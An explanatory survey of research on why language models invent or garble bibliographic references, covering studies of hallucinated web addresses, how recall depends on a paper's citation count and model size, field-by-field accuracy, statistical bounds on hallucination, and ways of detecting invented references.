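With web search alone, Claude sometimes changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one, such as Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. When it wrote entries from database results, it often left out the DOI, volume or pages but never gave a wrong value. Rao and Callison-Burch describe this as reconstruction from memory, but careless copying seems more likely, since a model working from memory would probably get some values wrong.

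The 82.7 percent is partly a result of the study's design. Szeider took the correct answers from the same database, so an exported entry could fail only if the model picked the wrong paper or found none. The wrong-paper rate barely changed across the three arrangements, which suggests that those errors came from the vague descriptions.

### Invented and dead web addresses

Models with search usually cite web addresses, and some of those addresses are false too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* covers ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that answered the same 100 research questions. Eight were models with search, and two were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report.

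The researchers tested whether each address worked and looked for the failed ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a failed address as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that a real page had gone offline, and as hallucinated if it did not. Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of addresses failed, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent were hallucinated.

The two research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7 percent, against 4.8 percent for the eight search models. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses and had a rate of 13.3 percent, against 4.6 to 4.8 percent for Google's search models. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent, below all four of OpenAI's search models (5.4 to 8.8 percent). Most of its failed addresses were stale, which suggests that it had retrieved real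 pages from an outdated index.

The paper calls its figures lower bounds, but gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive push the rate up, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as hallucinated.

In a second test, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Of the web addresses they gave, 8.2 percent failed, and the failure rate ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its highest failure rate, 17.4 percent, in medicine.

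Failed addresses are easy to detect, and capable models can correct them. The researchers gave the three models 435 of the questions and a checking tool called urlhealth. The share of failed addresses in the final answers fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano also used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes through 14 rounds. The tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits.

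### Later models and research agents

Tests from later in 2026 found fewer false references. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, all with search, on questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews. Of the 7,676 citations matched to real studies, 3.0 percent had a wrong detail such as the year or journal. The rate was 5.9 percent for Claude, 1.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.2 percent for Gemini. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, matched no real publication.

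These rates are not comparable with Rao and Callison-Burch's because Liu and colleagues did not ask for a particular format. An author and year, or the name of a trial, could be enough for a match, so a chatbot that gave few details had few chances to get one wrong.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) asked three systems from mid-2025 to search for literature on eight research projects and give complete references. Of the 641 references, 33 percent were perfect, 64 percent pointed to a real paper but had at least one wrong field, and 3 percent were fabricated. OpenAI's research agent, ChatGPT Deep Research, fabricated none, and 78 percent of its references were perfect, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two ordinary chatbots.

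In July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were perfect. This is a large improvement, but the sample is small. If errors were independent, a system that got 7 percent of references wrong would still produce 40 perfect ones about once in 18 attempts. Hell and colleagues think the improvement probably came from better use of tools and more computation per answer, rather than from the language model alone.

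Web addresses also seem more reliable in newer systems. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents, and at least 94 percent of links worked for each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test counted paywalled and blocked pages as failures, so the share of invented addresses was probably lower than the failure rate. But for those 11 models, the linked pages supported the claims in only 39 to 77 percent of cases.

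Some developers no longer let the model write bibliographic entries. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a research system in which a model writes only the search queries. A script sends them to Semantic Scholar, ranks the results by citation count and downloads the finished entries, with other databases as a fallback. This prevents the model from inventing an author or a page number, but the ranking favors papers that are already highly cited.

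## Which references and which parts of them models remember

Without search, a model gets references to famous works right far more often than references to obscure ones. The usual explanation is that famous works appear more often in the training text. Few outsiders can inspect that text, so researchers mostly use a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often it appears there.

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, telling it to leave a field blank if it was unsure, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong field, and 17 were fabricated.

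For the real papers, Niimi measured how closely each record matched the true one. Software turned both records into lists of numbers that reflect their wording and calculated a similarity score, which is 1 for identical records. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and the fitted line is

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each doubling of citations therefore adds about 0.06 to the score. A record with a high score can still contain serious errors. One scored 0.798 even though its co-authors, venue and page numbers were false.

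Niimi also reports two thresholds, neither of them sharp. The first is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the same scores, at about 90 citations, where Niimi sees a change from piecing records together to recalling them. By Niimi's coefficients, the curve rises from 10 to 90 percent of its range between about 1 and 6,000 citations. The second threshold, at about 1,200 citations, is where Niimi says near-verbatim recall begins. It is the lowest citation count (1,248) among the nearly perfect records, but GPT-4.1 still made errors in papers with 2,613, 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations, so near-perfect recall becomes possible for this model at roughly that level but is far from guaranteed.

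Another of Niimi's comparisons probably exaggerates the effect of a paper's fame. On a scale from 0 (fabricated) to 2 (correct), references above the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 and the rest averaged 0.725. But a nonexistent paper has no citations, so fabricated references fall into the lower group almost by definition. The two averages imply that at least 14 of the 17 fabricated references were in that group. If all 17 were, the real papers there averaged 1.09, and leaving out the fabricated ones shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.52 to 0.16.

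The sample is small and covers one model and one discipline. GPT-4.1 also chose the papers itself, so the results don't cover papers it was unlikely to name.

### Testing papers that the model did not choose

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, avoided this problem by choosing the papers themselves. They started with a random sample of 1.92 million journal and conference papers published up to 2019, with a median of seven citations. From these they drew 9,108 papers in eight disciplines, spread as evenly as possible over 13 citation ranges. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each paper's title and year and asked for the authors. The models could not search, and the prompt did not let them decline.

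The error rate is the number of wrong and missing names divided by the number of distinct names across the true and generated lists. If a paper has four authors and the model gives two of them plus two wrong names, the rate is 4/6, or 67 percent.

The error rate was above 98 percent for all three models on papers with at most two citations. It fell steadily as citations rose, to 36.4 percent for GPT-4o, 36.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.9 percent for Claude on papers with more than 4,096. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, even after Zhong and colleagues controlled for discipline, year, title length and number of authors. Only 178 of the 1.92 million papers have more than 4,096 citations, while 37 percent have two or fewer.

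Zhong and colleagues also checked whether papers with more citations appear more often in training text. They searched two open collections of training data for the title and first author of 6,048 papers. Papers with up to four citations almost never appeared, and papers with more than 128 appeared consistently more often. The three tested models were not trained on these collections, and the search missed mentions with slightly different punctuation or capitalization, but the trend supports using citation counts as a proxy for how often a paper appears in training text.

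Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested the role of training text directly, using trivia questions, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model, rose from 25 percent to above 55 percent. They then deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model from scratch. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full data. This shows that the documents themselves matter, and that models do worse on rare questions not only because those questions are harder. The experiment doesn't show how much each additional document adds, because they removed them all at once.

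Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, found a much weaker link between citations and memory. They gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between a paper's score and its citation count was 0.15.

Several features of the test could explain this. The models were small or medium-sized, and most of the citations came after their training data ended, so the 2026 counts are weak evidence of what the models had read. The test was also multiple choice, and picking out the right answer is easier than writing it. In Shen and colleagues' example, the question about a paper's title contains the title. If the real questions did too, about a quarter of the test required no memory. The result is a good reason not to treat citation count as a precise measure of exposure, especially for new papers, but it does little to weaken Zhong's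 finding.

### Larger models reach less famous papers

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "health" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

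Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives 0.12 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 100 works, it gives 0.40 for the larger model. Model size and topic together explain 60 percent of the variation.

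The effect of topic is hard to interpret because a model that must list ten papers has few to choose from on a small topic, such as the school dropout example with 32 works. A low score there need not mean that the model remembers each paper less well. A second analysis avoids this problem by looking only at the real papers that each model named. Their median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Niimi's thresholds are therefore probably specific to GPT-4.1, and a larger model should recall papers with fewer citations.

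The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues conclude that such a model is filling the author field with common surnames and may not be recalling any particular researcher.

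*EconCausal* (2025) includes a test in which 19 models received the setting, cause and outcome studied in an economics or finance paper and had to identify the paper. On average, models with private weights gave the correct title, journal and at least one correct author for 22.7 percent of 68 papers, compared with 0.6 percent for models with public weights. The private models may have done better because they are larger, because they trained on more academic text, or both.

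The best recent models name real papers most of the time. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, without letting it search. Software matched 78.3 percent of the references to real works when the model used little reasoning, and 84.8 percent when it used a lot. A match required nearly the same title and the right first author, but some of the other authors could be wrong.

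More reasoning adds no facts to the weights. It may help the model retrieve facts it already has, or lead it to choose papers it remembers better. The second explanation is plausible because only 37 percent of the references in the low-effort lists also appeared in the high-effort lists.

### How two famous papers become one

Fame does not protect a record from errors if another famous record resembles it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in the proceedings of a 2014 conference and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. Both describe a method of training two networks against each other. Asked for papers on the subject, GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a third, nonexistent title by the same authors:

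| Field | GPT-4.1's output | The 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives | Generative adversarial networks |
| Journal | Communications of the ACM | Communications of the ACM |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Volume and issue | 66(2) | 63(11) |
| Pages | 84–96 | 139–144 |

The author list fits both papers, so it doesn't steer the model toward either one. Their titles are also identical up to the middle of the last word. GPT-4.1 combined the ending "Nets" from the 2014 paper with the journal from the 2020 paper. The subtitle belongs to neither paper, and Niimi suggests that it comes from survey articles on the same method, which have similar titles.

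The model probably gave the wrong volume because it had already written the wrong year. Volume 63 appeared in 2020, so at one volume a year, volume 66 belongs to 2023. The details of the invented RFM reference were consistent with each other in the same way.

Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory that stores patterns and settles on the one nearest to its input. If two stored patterns are very similar, the network can settle on a blend of them. Niimi offers this as an analogy and did not examine GPT-4.1's internal workings in the experiment.

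### Accuracy field by field

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine open models. They asked for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles. Software compared each field with the OpenAlex database, and a model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93 percent of a sample of 200 labels. These are the shares of correct fields when the request was for 15 references:

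| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 29.1% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1% | 40.2% | 40.6% | 38.6% | 53.5% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 10.3% | 32.5% | 34.0% | 26.6% | 17.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (assistant) | 9.1% | 34.4% | 33.8% | 25.9% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| Moonlight-16B | 6.2% | 31.2% | 27.8% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 2.0% |
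| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 25.5% | 20.4% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 17.5% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4% | 10.9% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 29.2% | 18.8% | 3.0% |

Every model was least accurate on authors, always below 14 percent. The three lowest-scoring models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The two based on Qwen2.5 got fewer complete references right than ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, so this kind of training may have reduced their factual recall.

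Qwen2.5-32B's DOI score in the table looks wrong. It is higher than the model's title score, although a DOI is a long and mostly arbitrary string. The checking software looked up the DOI first if a reference had one. It may have accepted any DOI that led to a real work, then compared the reference's title and authors with that work even if the two were unrelated. In that case, the DOI scores are too high and some title and author scores are too low.

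Citation style made no measurable difference. Authors were wrong 86 to 89 percent of the time in all eight styles, and no field varied by more than 4 percentage points. But the models had to put every answer into the same five labeled fields, so this was a weak test of style. Asking for ordinary formatted references might give a different result.

Chen and colleagues report that the first two references in a list were the most accurate, and that errors rose sharply at the third and then leveled off. Their averages suggest that accuracy kept falling for some models. The Qwen3-30B assistant got 55.2 percent of titles right in lists of five, 43.1 percent in lists of ten and 34.4 percent in lists of fifteen. If the earlier references in longer lists were as accurate as those in shorter lists, the sixth to tenth titles were right about 31 percent of the time and the last five about 17 percent.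 Alternatively, asking for more references may make the whole list less accurate. Both explanations are consistent with a model that names the papers it remembers best and then has to fill the rest of the list.

#### Niimi's order of recall

Niimi used the 68 partly wrong references to study how the accuracy of each part of a reference changes with the paper's citation count. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations rose. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved only above that. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that web pages and articles often mention a title and a first author, whereas the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

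The accuracy of the year had almost no correlation with citation count (0.04), and Niimi concludes that models hardly learn the year. The prompt is a more likely cause, because it asked for recent papers and its formatting example was dated 2023. GPT-4.1 gave 2023 as the year in all four of the wrong records that Niimi prints beside the true ones, although the papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

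Leaving out the 15 correct references also makes the numeric fields look less accurate. Most of those 15 were to highly cited papers, so the remaining references to such papers all contained at least one mistake by GPT-4.1.

### Why authors can look like the best or the worst field

Chen and colleagues found that authors were the least accurate field, while Niimi found that a paper's first author is among the first things a model learns. Rao and Callison-Burch found that authors and entry type tied as the most accurate fields. The three studies used different tasks and scoring methods.

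Rao and Callison-Burch's test scored only the first author's name, which was in the prompt, so a model could get the author field right by copying it. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 79.6 percent. Of the 310 entries that no longer passed, 33 percent left out co-authors, 27 percent differed only in how the names were written, 23 percent had mostly different names, and 17 percent had extra authors.

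Chen gave the models only a topic and marked the whole author field right or wrong. To get the authors right, a model also had to recall a real paper, since an invented paper has no correct authors. Qwen2.5-32B got 40.2 percent of titles and 13.1 percent of author lists right. If the authors were right only when the title was also right, about a third of the correctly titled references had the right authors.

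Topaz, who also led the audit of PubMed Central, tested separately whether models could name a real paper and whether they could describe it correctly. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without search. In 7,581 answers, the models gave the title of a real paper and a working identifier for it. Of these answers, 97.1 percent had the right journal and 95.8 percent had the right year, but only 51.7 percent had the right author list. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest.

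These percentages apply only to papers that the model remembered well enough to identify. When the title was real but no identifier led to the paper, the journal was right in 67.7 percent of cases and the year in 65.0 percent.

| Study | What the model had | What counted as correct | Correct authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Title, first author, web search | First author's surname | 90.7% |
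| Rao and Callison-Burch | Title, first author, web search | Every surname | 79.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Passage with a missing reference | Every name the model listed, in order, for identified papers | 51.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Topic, 15 references per request | The whole author field | 3.4–13.3% |

Small chances of error add up across the names in an author list, as they do across the fields of a reference. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each name right, and the names are independent, it will get a list of five entirely right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and a list of ten 35 percent of the time. The same model would score 90 percent on a test that checks only one name.

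Names are not really independent. Accuracy in Rao and Callison-Burch's test fell much less than this calculation predicts, probably because a model that finds the right web page can copy the whole list. When a model answers from memory, later names are less reliable than earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues found that when GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author 41.7 percent of the time and the tenth 70.5 percent. A model also has to end the list in the right place, and for papers with a single author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names.

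Models that name real papers about equally often can differ greatly in how often they name the right authors. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6 percent. For those papers, Opus listed the correct authors 78.7 percent of the time and Sonnet 28.7 percent. A real title with a working DOI is therefore weak evidence that the listed authors are correct.

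## The statistical argument that some facts must be guessed

Models do worst on papers that their training text rarely or never mentions. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for some kinds of fact a pretrained model must make errors at a certain rate, even if its training text is entirely true. They also argue that references should not be one of these kinds, so the proof does not explain most invented references.

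### Facts that no pattern predicts

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that has learned how numbers work can infer that 572 is less than 120,523, even if that comparison was not in its training data. No rule gives a private person's birthday or what she ate last Tuesday, so a model that was not trained on such a fact can only guess.

In this argument, references count as arbitrary because no rule determines which ones are real. In practice, a model can guess part of a title from the paper's topic, but not a rare phrase such as "Iso-Value Curves". If a model could narrow each of four author names down to 1,000 researchers in the right field, about a trillion lists (1,000⁴) would still be possible, and only one would be correct. Knowing who usually works together would reduce that number, but seldom by enough to identify the correct list.

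### The share of facts that appear once

The proof uses an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose someone draws statements at random from a large source. The missing mass is the chance that the next statement will contain a fact not drawn before. Turing's estimate of it is the share of draws so far whose fact has come up exactly once. This works because any past draw can be treated as the next one, and its fact is new to the remaining draws only if it came up once.

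A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton, and the singleton rate is

sr = (number of singletons) / N

where N is the number of training statements, including repeats. If 200 of 1,000 statements contain a fact that appears nowhere else, the rate is 20 percent. About 20 percent of further statements from the same source would then contain facts missing from the training data.

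The singleton rate's denominator is N, the number of all statements, which is easy to confuse with the number of different facts. Suppose there are 1,000 different facts, of which 200 appear once and 800 appear six times each. Then 20 percent of the facts appear once, but N is 5,000, so the singleton rate is only 4 percent. OpenAI's researchers write that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This follows from their theorem only if the first 20 percent is a share of all statements.

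### The two bounds

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without any prompt. Their bound is

h ≥ sr − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

Here h is the share of the model's statements that are false, n is the number of training documents (with at most one fact in each), and η is the chance that the bound fails. The number s is set so that there are at most e⁻ˢ times as many true statements as plausible false ones. Mis is the model's miscalibration, its distance from perfect calibration on a scale from 0 to 1. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Similarly, a model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability have that probability, on average, in real text.

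The bound requires that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. Without the second condition, the bound can become useless for large training sets. *Innovation* (2026) gives an alternative for that case that does not depend on training set size, although the minimum error rate it guarantees is lower.

OpenAI's 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and may say that they don't know. With at least 99 percent probability,

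err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The error rate, err, weights each question by how often it appears in the source of the training data. E_c is the set of plausible wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set, which is 364 for birthdays. N is again the number of training statements, and δ is a simpler measure of miscalibration.

In the example with 1,000 statements and 200 singletons, the third term alone is 2.4, so the bound is negative and uninformative. With the same singleton rate and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays is 7.7 percent for a million statements and 18.0 percent for 100 million. The older bound is uninformative for birthdays at 99 percent confidence because each person has only 364 wrong dates, which makes its third term 0.82. That term is negligible for references, which have far more false alternatives.

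Neither bound can be much higher. Both papers describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the singleton rate.

### From writing statements to judging them

OpenAI's researchers prove their theorem by way of a simpler task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the test items come from the source of the training data, which contains only valid statements, and half are random errors. The language model serves as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of items it misjudges (iiv stands for "is it valid"), then

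err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors in writing:

- If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement's weight in the test is only half of 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.
- If it rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the real source does. Valid statements can take up little of it, since they are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to errors.

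A model that has never read a certain person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cutoff of 1/364, so every date is classified as wrong, including the right one, which makes up half of the test. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The true rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 percent.

The argument depends on calibration, which pretraining tends to produce. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, so training pushes δ toward zero. Post-training can undo this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. OpenAI's researchers therefore call hallucination inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says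 "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated. The researchers argue separately that finished assistants still guess because of how developers grade them.

### Experiments with singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which generate each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records with six items: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. The 50 percent figure is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

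Miao and Kearns then finetuned four small language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. The models again hallucinated less at lower rates, and they also learned faster. But every training set had 10,000 biographies, so a set with fewer singletons also described fewer people, at most about 5,800 at the lowest rate compared with nearly 10,000 at the highest. The models may have done better at lower rates partly because they had fewer people to learn about.

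The bound also allows a badly calibrated model to hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of finetuning. At a singleton rate of 27.65 percent, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent while its miscalibration rose. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

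This improvement doesn't mean the models knew more, because Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in freely written biographies, where a model can lower its rate by returning more often to people it knows well. When they prompted the small T5 model for a particular person's details, its error rate dipped slightly after the repetition and then stayed level, whereas under ordinary training it kept falling slowly. This method would probably not help much if someone wanted to know who wrote a particular paper.

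### Why references should be an exception

Kalai and Vempala expect few references to be singletons. Authors and institutions list their papers on CVs and websites, and scholarly indexes compete to be complete, so even a paper that nobody cites often appears in several places. If the singleton rate is close to zero, the bound is too, and it does not imply that a model must invent titles. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of OpenAI's paper published in *Nature*, repeats this reasoning and suggests that the model itself is the cause. It notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text.

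Obscure papers may appear in training data less often than estimated. Zhong and colleagues searched two open training collections and found almost none of the papers with four or fewer citations. Developers also remove duplicate text before training, which could leave a paper with one mention or none.

Even so, the singleton rate for references could be low, because it is a share of mentions, not of papers. Suppose a collection mentions 90 papers once each and 10 papers 500 times each. Singletons make up 90 percent of the papers but only 90 of the 5,090 mentions, or 1.8 percent. The bound would then allow an error rate as low as 1.8 percent if people ask about each paper in proportion to how often the text mentions it.

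Users who want literature on a narrow topic ask about obscure papers far more often than the training text mentions them, and Zhong and colleagues did the same when they spread their sample across citation ranges. The error rate on such requests can be close to 100 percent even though the singleton rate is low. Papers that the training text omits or mentions only once can therefore explain many of the errors on obscure work, but not errors on well-known work, such as those GPT-4.1 made in Niimi's test on papers with more than 10,000 citations.

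Another possibility is that the same reference appears in different and incomplete forms. One text may have only "Chitturi et al., 2007", another may reduce first names to initials, and a third may cut off a long author list. OpenAI's theorem assumes a single way to write each fact, and the company's researchers expect more errors if there are several. Kalai and Vempala's result allows a separate singleton rate for each type of fact, so in principle one could count each field separately. A paper's title might appear fifty times, its full author list twice and its page numbers once. This would fit Topaz and colleagues' finding that models typically name the first author correctly and invent the rest. But none of these theoretical or experimental papers counts references in real training text, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

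### How many exposures, and how much memory

Kalai and Vempala suggest that models lack the capacity to store so many facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured that capacity by training models from scratch on synthetic biographies of up to 20 million people, including details such as birth date, university and employer. Because they chose the details at random, they knew how much information the data contained. For example, a choice among 300 universities takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and a whole biography takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name. They used each model's prediction errors to calculate how many of these bits it had learned.

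When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times.

A paper with five mentions is not a singleton, but five is far fewer than 100 exposures. This could explain why recall keeps improving well beyond the second mention, and why near-perfect records in Niimi's test began only at about 1,200 citations. But the exposure figures are averages over whole datasets, not the minimum number needed for a single fact. The largest models in these experiments had only half a billion weights, and bigger ones may need fewer exposures.

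The table gives a rough estimate of how many weights a model would need to store 100 million references if each takes 48 bits, like a synthetic biography, or 200 bits. The 200-bit figure is a guess that allows 20 bits for each of four authors (enough to pick out one name in a million), 80 for the title and 40 for the year, venue, volume and pages.

| Training conditions | Bits stored per weight | Weights needed at 48 bits | Weights needed at 200 bits |
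|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 2.4 billion | 10 billion |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 4.8 billion | 20 billion |
| 100 exposures, mostly junk text | 0.05 | 96 billion | 400 billion |

Even under the best conditions, storing the references would take at least 30 percent of the weights in a model with 8 billion, and possibly more than all of them. The largest models have much more room. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated the effective size of private models from how many obscure facts they recall, and put GPT-4.1 at about 2.2 trillion weights, with a range of 0.7 to 6.9 trillion. By the central estimate, the references would take up less than half a percent of GPT-4.1's weights under the best conditions and about 18 percent under the worst. The model would also need room for everything else it learns. Li cites an estimate that storing every fact in Wikidata, a public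 database, would take about a trillion weights.

A model can have room for a fact and still not learn it. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably give both the research area of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations and one real detail about them, such as a paper or a co-author. Across 93 open models, accuracy on Li's questions rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, while newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Larger models may do better because they have more space or because they learn more from each exposure, and Li's test can't separate the two. In the largest models, too few mentions are a more likely cause of missing references than lack of space, since all 100 million records would fit by this rough calculation.

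## Whether a model can tell that it does not know a reference

A model that never learned who wrote a paper could still avoid a false reference by leaving the author field blank. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to do this when it was unsure, but most of its references contained errors. To follow such an instruction, a model needs some internal signal that separates stored facts from guesses.

A wrong author list can arise in at least three ways:

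- The fact is absent. The names are not in the weights, because the training text rarely or never gave them.
- The fact is present but not produced. The weights hold the right names, but other names get a higher probability when the model writes its answer.
- The model wrongly treats a name as familiar. It has learned something else about the person or paper, and this triggers an answer where it would otherwise have declined.

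All three produce the same kind of false reference, so researchers have to question the model repeatedly or examine its internal workings to tell them apart.

### Asking three times who wrote a paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing, and 46.8 percent of GPT-4's titles met that test. They then questioned each model about its own titles in separate sessions, without access to its earlier answers. The direct check asked ten times whether the title existed and counted the yeses. The indirect check asked three times who the authors were and measured how much the lists overlapped.

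In one example, a model said that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but gave its authors as Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in one session and as Braverman, Garg, Pankratov and Weinstein in another.

Inconsistent answers suggest an invention because no training text links an invented title to particular names. If a model gives author list i with probability pᵢ, two independent answers agree with probability

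p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

A model that has learned the real record might give the right list 90 percent of the time, so two of its answers would match at least 81 percent of the time. If a model instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 plausible lists, two answers would match 1 percent of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For GPT-4, the indirect check reached 0.878 and the best direct check reached 0.887. The indirect check was better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two checks worked best for every model.

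Agreement between a model's answers shows only that it guesses consistently, and it can consistently guess the wrong names. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper whose authors the model never learned. This could happen often, since models frequently name a real paper and invent its co-authors.

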